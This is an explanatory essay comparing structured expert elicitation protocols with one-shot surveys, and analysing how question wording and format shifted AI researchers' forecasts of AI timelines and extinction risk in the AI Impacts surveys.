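# What structured elicitation adds over one-shot surveys of AI researchers

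## Two ways of asking experts about the future of AI

Expert elicitation means collecting judgments from specialists on questions that the available data cannot settle. Many questions about the future of artificial intelligence are of this kind, and researchers have usually put them to experts in questionnaires. A prominent example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published at leading AI venues.

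*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two headline dates from that round. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL means that for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though one would expect the events to arrive close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

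This survey was one-shot, meaning that everyone answered once and alone, without seeing others' answers or having a chance to revise their own. Structured elicitation collects expert judgments under a fixed protocol meant to reduce known errors, for example by showing people one another's answers, requiring written reasons, or setting test questions. It usually involves fewer people and takes much more of their time.

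### How a mass survey works

AI Impacts identified about 21,800 authors who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. It sent an advance notice, then an invitation, then at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make people with strong feelings about AI risk less likely to seek out or avoid the survey. In a small pilot, people offered $50 responded at a much higher rate than people offered nothing, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of the people contacted there responded. The team estimated that the median respondent took 16 minutes.

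To keep it that short, the software gave each person a random subset of the questions, so the HLMI date is based on 1,714 answers and the FAOL date on 774. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the sample got fixed-years questions (how likely is this within 10, 20 or 50 years?) and half got fixed-probabilities questions (in how many years will the chance reach 10%, 50% or 90%?).

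Turning this into a single date takes two more steps. The analyst fits a smooth curve through each person's three points, then combines the curves. Both steps involve judgment calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves often used for waiting times, and took the mean. So 2047 is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. If one respondent's curve is at 80% in 2047 and another's is at 20%, the average is 50%, although neither person thinks there is a 50% chance by 2047.

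About 200 participants gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later year than by an earlier one, which is logically impossible, and the analysts discarded those answers. Nobody asked these participants what they had meant, and a one-shot survey has no step for doing so.

AI Impacts took some care in designing the survey. According to its *FAQ* on methods, the team tested the questions on people who talked aloud while answering, and it asks about the same topic in several ways to see whether the wording matters. In the same document, AI Impacts treats the results as rough estimates, not reliable forecasts.

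### Four protocols

*Review of SEE guidelines* catalogues published guidance on structured expert elicitation, including a version of Delphi, the IDEA protocol and the classical model. The persuasion tournament is more recent.

The Delphi method was developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes a series of questionnaires "interspersed with controlled opinion feedback". In the first round, each expert answers alone and anonymously. The organisers calculate the median and the quartiles (the values that bound the lowest and highest quarters of the answers) and send these back with the same question. The experts may then revise their answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers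 invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. The median of the last round becomes the group's answer.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists the faults of committees that the Delphi procedure is meant to correct: the person who talks most has the most influence, much of the talk has little to do with the problem, and members feel pressure to conform. Anonymity reduces the influence of the most talkative member, and controlled feedback cuts down the irrelevant talk. Because the group's answer is a statistic, nobody has to agree to a consensus.

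The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi that restores discussion among the experts. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes it for use in conservation and natural resource management. *Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018) explains that people in these fields often have to decide on incomplete data. Experts first study the question and write down a private estimate. To estimate a quantity, they give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their degree of confidence that the truth lies inside the range. They give the extremes first to discourage them from fixing on a best guess and then drawing a narrow range around it. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates without names, and the group discusses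 them. The discussion is meant to let experts swap evidence and find out where they have read the question differently, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages those. If the ESPAI respondents had gone through such a discussion, someone would probably have asked how an occupation differs from a set of tasks.

Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts instead of having them exchange views. For each question, an expert gives three values, which the truth should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Some are test questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should on average have one true value fall below the lowest number, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest. If five true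 values fall in each of these four intervals instead, the expert's ranges are far too narrow. A standard statistical test puts the probability of so poor a match arising by chance at about 0.00014, and that probability is the expert's calibration score. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, since experts could otherwise play safe by giving wide ones. The organisers multiply the two scores to get a weight, set the weight to zero for experts below a cut-off, and take the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

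The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. The tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), brought together superforecasters and specialists on existential threats. The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a set of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses it for the top 2% of that project's forecasters each year. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a repeated survey, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as monthly questions to experts and the public.

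XPT participants began with private forecasts, then debated first within their own group and later in mixed teams. They wrote out their reasons and could revise their forecasts throughout. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts. The discussion lasted four months, but neither group changed its forecasts very much. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored for decades, so participants also predicted one another's forecasts, which the organisers could check at once.

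| | Private first estimate | Feedback | Discussion | Reasons | Test questions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot survey | Yes, and it is final | No | No | No | No | No |
| Delphi | Yes | Median and quartiles | No | From outliers | No | No |
| IDEA | Yes | Others' estimates | Yes, with a facilitator | Yes, in the discussion | Optional | Optional |
| Classical model | Yes, and it is final | No | Not required | Not required | Yes | Yes, on the tests |
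| Persuasion tournament | Yes | Others' forecasts | Yes, for months | Yes, in writing | No | Yes |

Practitioners also combine these protocols. For example, Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and Performance Weighting for Expert Elicitation* pairs IDEA with weights of the kind Cooke introduced. Because protocols are combined in so many ways, a good result for one applies to another only if both include the component that produced the result.

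### Stability and accuracy

A protocol can improve answers in two different ways, by making them more stable or more accurate. An answer is stable if it changes little when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning, or asks it again when no new evidence has come in. A forecast is accurate if it is close to what happened. Most complaints about the AI surveys concern stability, but decision-makers presumably care about accuracy.

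Experts can settle on a stable answer that is inaccurate. Suppose five engineers estimate how many thousand robots a country will install next year, and the true figure turns out to be 100. Privately they write 20, 30, 40, 90 and 120. The organiser reports the median, 40, and in the next round they write 35, 38, 40, 45 and 60. The gap between highest and lowest has shrunk from 100 to 25, and if the organiser asked again next week, the median would very likely still be 40. That is 60 too low, and the two engineers whose first estimates were closest have moved further from the true figure.

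A milder version of this appears in real data. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that in most cases the spread of answers narrowed with every round. Accuracy improved less consistently. In one of the experiments in *The Delphi Method*, 23 people answered 20 factual questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. The new median was closer to the truth on eight questions, no better or worse on eight, and further away on four. Over the whole series, Dalkey found that accuracy improved more often than not, but convergence alone would not have shown this.

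Forecasts can also be accurate without being stable. A panel's members might give each of a set of events an 80% chance under one wording of the question and 95% under another. If all the events happen, both sets of answers will look good, but nobody could have said beforehand which number the panel believed.

When experts' answers change with the wording of a question, that is evidence that the answers are inaccurate. If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are really the same event, 2047 and 2116 cannot both be good estimates of its date. A difference in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance is called a framing effect. Grace and colleagues argue, against their own results, that where this effect is large, even the pooled answer is probably not an accurate guide. Stable answers are much weaker evidence of accuracy,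 because a group with a shared misconception can give the same wrong answer under any wording.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The accuracy of a forecast of a quantity can be measured by its distance from the true value. Accuracy is harder to measure for a probability, because an event either happens or doesn't, so a forecast of 70% is never exactly right. One check is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts.

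The Brier score gives a number to each forecast. For every possible outcome, take the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), square it, and add up the squares. Lower is better and zero is perfect. Mellers and colleagues use the question whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster gives 60% to Assad staying and 40% to Assad going. Assad stayed, so the score is

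(1 − 0.60)² + (0 − 0.40)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

If Assad had gone, the score would have been 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The chapter gives 0.16 and 0.36, which count only one outcome. Both conventions are in use, and two-outcome scores are twice as large. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.50 when both outcomes are counted and 0.25 when only one is. Anyone comparing scores between studies has to check which convention each study uses.

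The errors are squared so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q. Under the one-outcome version, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Either exaggerating or hedging worsens the expected score.

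A forecaster can be better calibrated than another and still have a worse Brier score. Suppose seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.42 (using the two-outcome version, where lower is better). A second forecaster gives 90% to the seven events that happen and 20% to the three that don't. This forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, being too cautious at both ends, but scores 0.038 because the Brier score also reflects how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, which calibration alone does not measure.

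None of this works until the outcome is known. A forecast for 2047 has no Brier score yet.

### What averaging already does

Structured protocols end with a group answer, which is usually better than a typical member's. Most of that advantage may come from averaging the members' answers rather than from the protocol itself.

The median of a set of answers is at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, however they are distributed, and the error of the mean is never larger than the average individual error. Dalkey called this a near-tautology. If the truth is 100 and three experts answer 70, 90 and 170, their errors are 30, 10 and 70, about 37 on average. Their mean answer is 110, which is wrong by 10, because the low and high guesses largely cancel out. This happens without any communication between the experts.

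How far this can go depends on the kind of error. Let each expert's answer be the truth plus a bias b that all of them share, plus a random error of typical size σ that is independent from one person to the next. The expected squared error of the average of n answers is then

b² + σ²/n.

Adding people shrinks the random term towards zero but leaves the shared bias, b, unchanged. Shared bias showed up in Dalkey's experiments, where the group medians missed by appreciably more than sampling error alone would explain. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people contributed to the HLMI date, so the random term must be tiny. Grace and colleagues note that the confidence band around their 2023 curve is narrower than the 2022 band because the sample was bigger, not because respondents agreed more. Giving the same survey to another thousand researchers would narrow the band again without reducing b.

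A structured protocol can help in two ways. It can reduce the bias that experts share, for example by bringing in evidence that most of them lacked, or it can give more weight to people who make smaller errors. It can also do harm, because once experts see each other's answers, their errors are no longer independent and cancel out less. Mellers and colleagues give this as the statistical case for having forecasters work alone. They give the case for teams as well, which is that people share information and push each other to try harder.

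The fair comparison for any protocol is therefore the unaided average, meaning the mean or median of answers from people who had no contact with each other. Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, call such collections of people "statistical groups" and use them as one of the benchmarks for Delphi. Comparing a protocol with a single expert, or comparing its members' answers before and after, makes the protocol look better than it is. In Dalkey's data, for example, individual scores improved a lot between the first round and the second, but much of that improvement came from people with wild first answers moving towards the median. The median itself became only a little more accurate, so taking the first-round median and stopping there would have given most of the benefit.

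## What happens when surveys of AI researchers reword the same question

In its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts asked researchers when machines will match humans, randomly assigning them different versions of the question. The survey is therefore also a set of experiments. The groups differ only by chance, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

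Low response rates (15% in 2023 and 17% in 2022) don't undermine this comparison. The respondents may well be unrepresentative of the field, but because the sample was divided at random, both halves contain the same kind of volunteer. People who dropped out after seeing their version could still distort the comparison, but Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. The analysts then discarded about 3% of the answers on milestones as self-contradictory, too few to matter much.

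The experiments can show that the sample's answer depends on a question's wording, but not what any one researcher would have said on seeing both versions, because each respondent saw only one.

### Asking for a date or for a probability

Half of the respondents received probabilities and gave dates (the fixed-probabilities format), while the other half received dates and gave probabilities (fixed-years). Each respondent kept the same format throughout the survey. In principle the format shouldn't matter. Someone who thinks high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when given 50%, and "50%" when given 20 years.

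In 2023, the pooled forecast from the 875 people who gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached a 50% chance after 17 years. The pooled forecast from the 837 who gave probabilities instead took 34 years to reach 50%.

The gap also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, so curve-fitting alone doesn't explain it. Respondents asked when the probability would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years, while those asked for the probability at set numbers of years gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% only at 40 years.

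For HLMI, the longest fixed period was 40 years, although descriptions of the survey usually list the periods as 10, 20 and 50. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that the difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and that they kept it so the rounds would stay comparable.

The same thing happened with narrower milestones. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could fully do the job of a retail salesperson by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. The median probability for 2073 was 90%, but at least 85% of those asked when the chance would reach 90% named an earlier year. Questions that gave a year and asked for a probability also produced systematically later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. Laboratory experiments on question format offer some explanations.

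Nobody knows which format gives the better forecast, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint of their paper, and they give the two equal weight. That is a reasonable default, but it makes the headline date partly a product of the survey's design. The 2023 survey would have put even odds of HLMI at about 2040 if everyone had answered fixed-probabilities questions, and at about 2057 if everyone had answered fixed-years questions.

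The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the most publicized change over time, a 13-year shift in the pooled date for HLMI from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts used the same mix of formats in both years, so subtracting one year's date from the other's removes any constant bias. Grace and colleagues also checked the change within the fixed-probabilities format alone and found that the time until even odds of HLMI had shortened by about 12 years, with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than either date.

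### Asking about tasks or about occupations

An even larger gap separates HLMI from full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI requires machines to beat human workers at "every task", while FAOL requires that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" on the same terms. (The FAOL definition calls an occupation a "task".) Both versions included instructions to disregard work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

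In the 2022 survey, the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2164, a gap of 104 years. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. In 2016 the dates were 2061 for HLMI and either 2136 or 2138 for FAOL, since Grace and colleagues give one figure in their text and the other in a table. The gap is much smaller for a 10% chance, which respondents in 2023 gave to HLMI by 2027 and to FAOL by 2037.

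Again, the raw medians show the gap without any fitted curves:

| 2023 median answer | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance by the longest date offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 10% | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 70 | 0% | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

The inherited mistake about years makes the last column awkward to compare, but it can't have caused the gap, because the FAOL group was asked about a period ten years longer and still gave a much lower probability.

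Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are so far apart. They point to two other differences between the questionnaires, and their preprint adds two ways respondents may have read the questions differently.

One difference is an instruction. Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a war or a collapse in research funding would therefore have had a reason to give later dates for FAOL. Some arithmetic suggests that this can't be the main cause. In the fixed-years format, the average probability within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Suppose the two events are the same, and that a disruption would rule out FAOL entirely. The average respondent would then have to expect such a disruption with a probability of about

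1 − 12.3/34.7 ≈ 65%.

If automation could still go ahead after a disruption, the figure would have to be even higher. The ten-year answers (18.3% and 6.0%) give about 67%, so respondents would have to expect nearly all of this disruption within the first decade. It seems unlikely that the average researcher is that pessimistic, though some may be.

The other difference is in the questions that came before. People in the FAOL group first gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Before reaching the FAOL question, they also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and dated that too. After thinking about such a hard case, they could hardly give an earlier date for all occupations together. The HLMI group got no such prompt and may have been thinking of typical tasks. If this is the explanation, the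 later dates might be the more carefully considered ones.

But the run-up of questions probably doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, which appears before the last question in the series. The pooled dates for surgeon and AI researcher were later than the pooled date for HLMI, although surgery and AI research are surely among the tasks that HLMI covers. Respondents also expected machines to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but only 24 years to become better than humans at everything. The word "occupation" may push dates back, but it can't explain the answer about mathematics. People seem to give a later date when they picture something specific and difficult than when they consider "every task" in the abstract.

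The two questions may also have meant different things to respondents. After testing the questions, Grace and colleagues thought that some respondents might picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The occupations that respondents named as the last to be automated give this only weak support, because people thinking mainly of robots would presumably have named more manual jobs, such as plumbing. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, health care with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39.

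Respondents may also have taken FAOL to mean that employers would actually have replaced their workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". People hurrying through a 16-minute survey could easily make the same mistake.

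AI Impacts could separate these explanations with a further experiment that gives half of the HLMI group the questions about single occupations first and shows both groups the instruction about disruption. So far it has preferred continuity. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions that year were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. This makes answers comparable across years, but every round also repeats the same uncontrolled differences.

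A third way of estimating a date relied less on respondents' intuitions about the distant future. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. For example, covering a fifth of the distance in five years implies 25 years for all of it. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This agreement with the HLMI estimate is hard to interpret because each projection covers one area of research, and there is no obvious rule for how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

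### How three answers become a curve

All of the pooled dates depend on the gamma curves that the analysts fitted to each person's three answers, and respondents never saw these curves. In a gamma distribution, the chance of the event arriving around time t is proportional to

t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ).

The number k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches it along the time axis. F(t) is the resulting probability that the event has happened by time t. For each respondent, a program looks for the k and θ that minimize the sum of (p − F(t))² over the three answers, where p is the stated probability.

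A hypothetical respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years fits these answers closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88%.

Other people's answers fit less well. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that when the fit is difficult, the program tends to match two answers and ignore the third. One real respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. The squared-error rule penalizes this mismatch only slightly, because 0.90 and 0.9998 are about 0.1 apart.

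Adamczewski refitted everything with curves that pass through all three points. He also tried an error rule that penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily. Neither change affected the pooled result much, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The averaging matters more. Suppose two people give the answers above and a third says that HLMI will never happen. The pooled probability at any date is then two thirds of F(t), so it never rises above 67%. It reaches 50% when F(t) reaches 75%, which takes about 35 years, even though two of the three people gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. Taking the median of the three curves instead would keep the date at 20 years.

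Analysts can't escape this by averaging the dates themselves. In 2023 they coded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean answer for even odds of FAOL comes out at 784,000 years. It takes fewer than 1% of respondents to do that. Averaging probabilities prevents such answers from swamping everything, but they still pull on the upper part of the curve. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the pooled chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. (His 2110 differs slightly from the published 2116.)

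He also looked at how individual answers are distributed. For FAOL by 2100, one large group of respondents has curves close to 0% and another large group has curves close to 100%, so a pooled probability near the middle describes hardly any of them. Opinion on HLMI is also widely spread, but it doesn't split into two such distinct groups.

### Combining the wordings into one date

Since HLMI and FAOL seem to describe the same event, Adamczewski treats them as two versions of one question and pools the answers. More people answered the HLMI version, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two equal weight. He kept both the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, as the original analysis did, but took the median of the curves instead of the mean. The combined curve reaches a 20% probability in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

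The headline date therefore moves from 2047 to 2073, or from 24 years after the survey to 50. Nearly all of the shift comes from including the FAOL answers. Adamczewski notes that his other changes barely change the year in which each question reaches a 50% probability. They matter more for later dates, where the median is not affected by the few respondents who expect to wait centuries.

His main reason for pooling is that readers will remember only one number, usually the earlier one. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 results, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these gave only HLMI, and one gave both. AI Impacts had done something similar in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, where it gave a 37-year wait for HLMI as the headline and admitted to "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL data.

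Pooling corrects for this selective reporting, but 2073, like 2047, depends on how the wordings are weighted. Pooling weights the two equally, and there is no particular reason to do so. If AI Impacts had added a second question about occupations and each of the three questions had received a third of the weight, the date would probably have been later. Adding a second question about tasks instead would probably have made it earlier. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that this pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence in choosing the median over the mean.

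He would rather people didn't quote a single year. He suggests saying instead that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. He also shows how much the answers vary, with the middle half of respondents' curves running from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Some of that range is real disagreement, and some comes from people having answered different questions. He notes in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable".

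### Rewordings that changed little

Not every change of wording has such an effect. In 2023, half of the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models. The extra example made no detectable difference to how much they thought society should prioritise the field.

The more important case is human extinction. The 5% figure from the 2023 survey made headlines, and *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, criticized it. AI Impacts used four questions related to extinction. Every respondent divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also got one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

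| Question, 2023 | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues take the agreement between these answers as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a non-trivial risk. AI Impacts argues more broadly in its methods FAQ that misconceptions about the survey have led people to underrate its robustness. The evidence is good for the limited claim that most respondents see some real risk. A majority gave at least 5% under every wording, and only a very large framing effect would turn that into a majority who see no risk.

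The table gives less reason to trust the exact number. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the median was 10% for the loss-of-control question and 5% for the general one. Different people answered the two questions, so the inconsistency is in the sample as a whole, not in any individual's answers. Perhaps mentioning loss of control helped people imagine how a catastrophe could happen.

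The 100-year limit lowered the share of answers at 10% or more from 47% to 41%. One would expect a small drop, since the limit excludes only risk more than a century away. A reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* remarked that it would be far-fetched, though logically possible, for much of the risk to lie that far off.

Medians also make the answers look steadier than they are. People asked for a small probability tend to write 5% or 10%, so many opinions can shift before the median moves from one round number to the next. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. Means also differ more than medians between wordings. The mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*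 (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general extinction question. One likely reason is that the question about an extremely bad outcome made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less room for a large answer on any one.

All four extinction questions also asked for a percentage, so they didn't test the effect of changing the answer format. In the timing questions, that change produced the largest gap between two versions with the same definition. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on the public have produced far bigger swings in extinction estimates by changing how people answer.

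### Who replied, and what the same people said later

Framing effects are separate from nonresponse bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias using public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

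The under-represented groups mostly had similar views to other respondents, which limits how much these imbalances matter. Women expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they made up only about a tenth of both groups. The clearest difference in timing was that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. AI Impacts also widened the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but the expected date for HLMI differed by only about three months depending on which venues respondents came from.

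This kind of comparison can only cover traits that appear in public records, which leaves out strong feelings about AI risk, the trait critics worry about most. The best evidence on those feelings is indirect. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 7.6% said so about when such machines would arrive, so activists clearly didn't dominate the sample. But people who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher answers to the extinction questions, with a median of 9%, against 5% among those who had thought about it little.

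*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a much more self-selected group, an audience at Harvard University who answered a lightly adapted version of the general extinction question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. The gap can't be attributed to self-selection alone, because the audience were also different kinds of people, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered over two years later. Still, no rewording among the researchers moved the mean by nearly as much.

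AI Impacts has published the results of its 2024 survey round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This may mean that timelines shortened again, as they did between 2022 and 2023. Each round draws a new sample, so the surveys can't show whether individual researchers changed their minds.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences. AI Impacts had drawn the sample for its 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) from the same conferences. Of the 2,652 people invited in 2019, 524 took part. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly, while the ESPAI median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Most rewordings within ESPAI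 produced a smaller relative difference than this.

Zhang and colleagues also recontacted people who had answered in 2016. As a group, these respondents had given a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062, and three years later they moved that date to 2076. The panel was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, so it may be noise. Even a significant change would have been hard to interpret, because three years of AI research had given people good reason to update. Measuring how much researchers' answers drift for no reason would require asking them again within a few weeks.

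## Experiments on question format: dates, probabilities, percentages and odds

The AI surveys don't establish which question format gives better forecasts. Psychologists and economists have tested this in controlled experiments, mostly with students or paid volunteers, using questions whose answers were known soon enough to score the forecasts.

### Fixing the probability or fixing the value

Experiments outside AI mostly use questions about quantities other than dates. Their equivalent of a fixed-years question is a fixed-values question, in which the organiser supplies values of the quantity and the forecaster gives probabilities. Psychologists call the answers to fixed-probabilities questions quantile forecasts.

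In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people recruited online make forecasts in two formats. One question was about the closing value of the US dollar in Russian rubles on May 31, 2024. In the fixed-probabilities format, people named five exchange rates that they thought the true rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling at or below. In the fixed-values format, they divided 100% among five ranges, from below 80 rubles to 95 and above.

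The five surveys used five sets of six questions. Each person answered the same two sets in the first and last surveys, but with the formats swapped, so someone who first named exchange rates for a set later gave probabilities for it. A person's first and last scores in the same format therefore came from different questions. If the two scores agree, the format is measuring a skill that carries over from one question to another.

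| | Fixed probabilities | Fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys | .58 | .26 |
| Variation in that accuracy explained by accuracy in the three surveys between | 66% | 17% |
| Internal consistency of a six-question set (1 is perfect) | .54 to .76 | .06 to .56 |

The last row shows how consistently the same people forecast well across the questions in a set. Fixed probabilities did better for every set in both surveys.

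These figures measure how reliable the skill scores are, not whether either format brings answers closer to the truth. Zhu and colleagues also had to use a different scoring rule for each format, so they couldn't compare accuracy directly, and some of the gap in reliability seems to come from the rules. In their simulations, fixed-values scores bunched together when a quantity turned out about as expected. When it turned out very differently, only poor forecasters who had made an extreme bet and got lucky could get a perfect score. For example, if most people expected the dollar to close at about 87 rubles and it closed at 97, a perfect score would require putting all the probability on the top range, which few sensible people would do.

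The fixed-probabilities format also confused more people. Some participants gave five values in descending order, which is incoherent because a rate with a 95% chance of not being exceeded can't be lower than one with a 5% chance. Others gave values that rose and then fell like a bell curve, perhaps because they thought they were drawing the distribution.

An older experiment, *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008), slightly favoured fixed values over fixed probabilities. Participants stated their uncertainty through a series of comparisons, adjusting a value against a fixed probability (shown as a coloured share of a wheel) in one method and a probability against a fixed value in the other. Fixing the value gave a small but consistent advantage in accuracy and precision, and it produced fewer answers in an impossible order. It was also a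 little faster, and most participants preferred it. David Budescu also worked on the study by Zhu and colleagues, which also found that fixed probabilities lead to more incoherent answers. The studies' other results don't really conflict, because the 2008 experiment compared the accuracy of the answers, while Zhu and colleagues compared how well scores identify good forecasters.

A third experiment suggests that the better format depends on what the organiser knows. *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2020) compared formats with 327 students in Frankfurt. Some students gave probabilities for four preset ranges, while others named three values without hearing any percentages. To get the 25% value, for example, the experimenters asked for a number and said that an overestimate would cost three times as much as an underestimate. To minimise the expected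 cost, a person should name a value that the truth has a 25% chance of falling below.

The students estimated quantities such as the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and a past temperature in Frankfurt. They then received some information, such as the result of six of the dice, and estimated again. Before the new information, naming values and using preset ranges were about equally accurate on everything except the dots, where preset ranges helped. Afterwards, naming values was at least as accurate on everything but the dots. Eyting and Schmidt suspect that people who had seen preset ranges stayed too close to them and so made less use of the new information.

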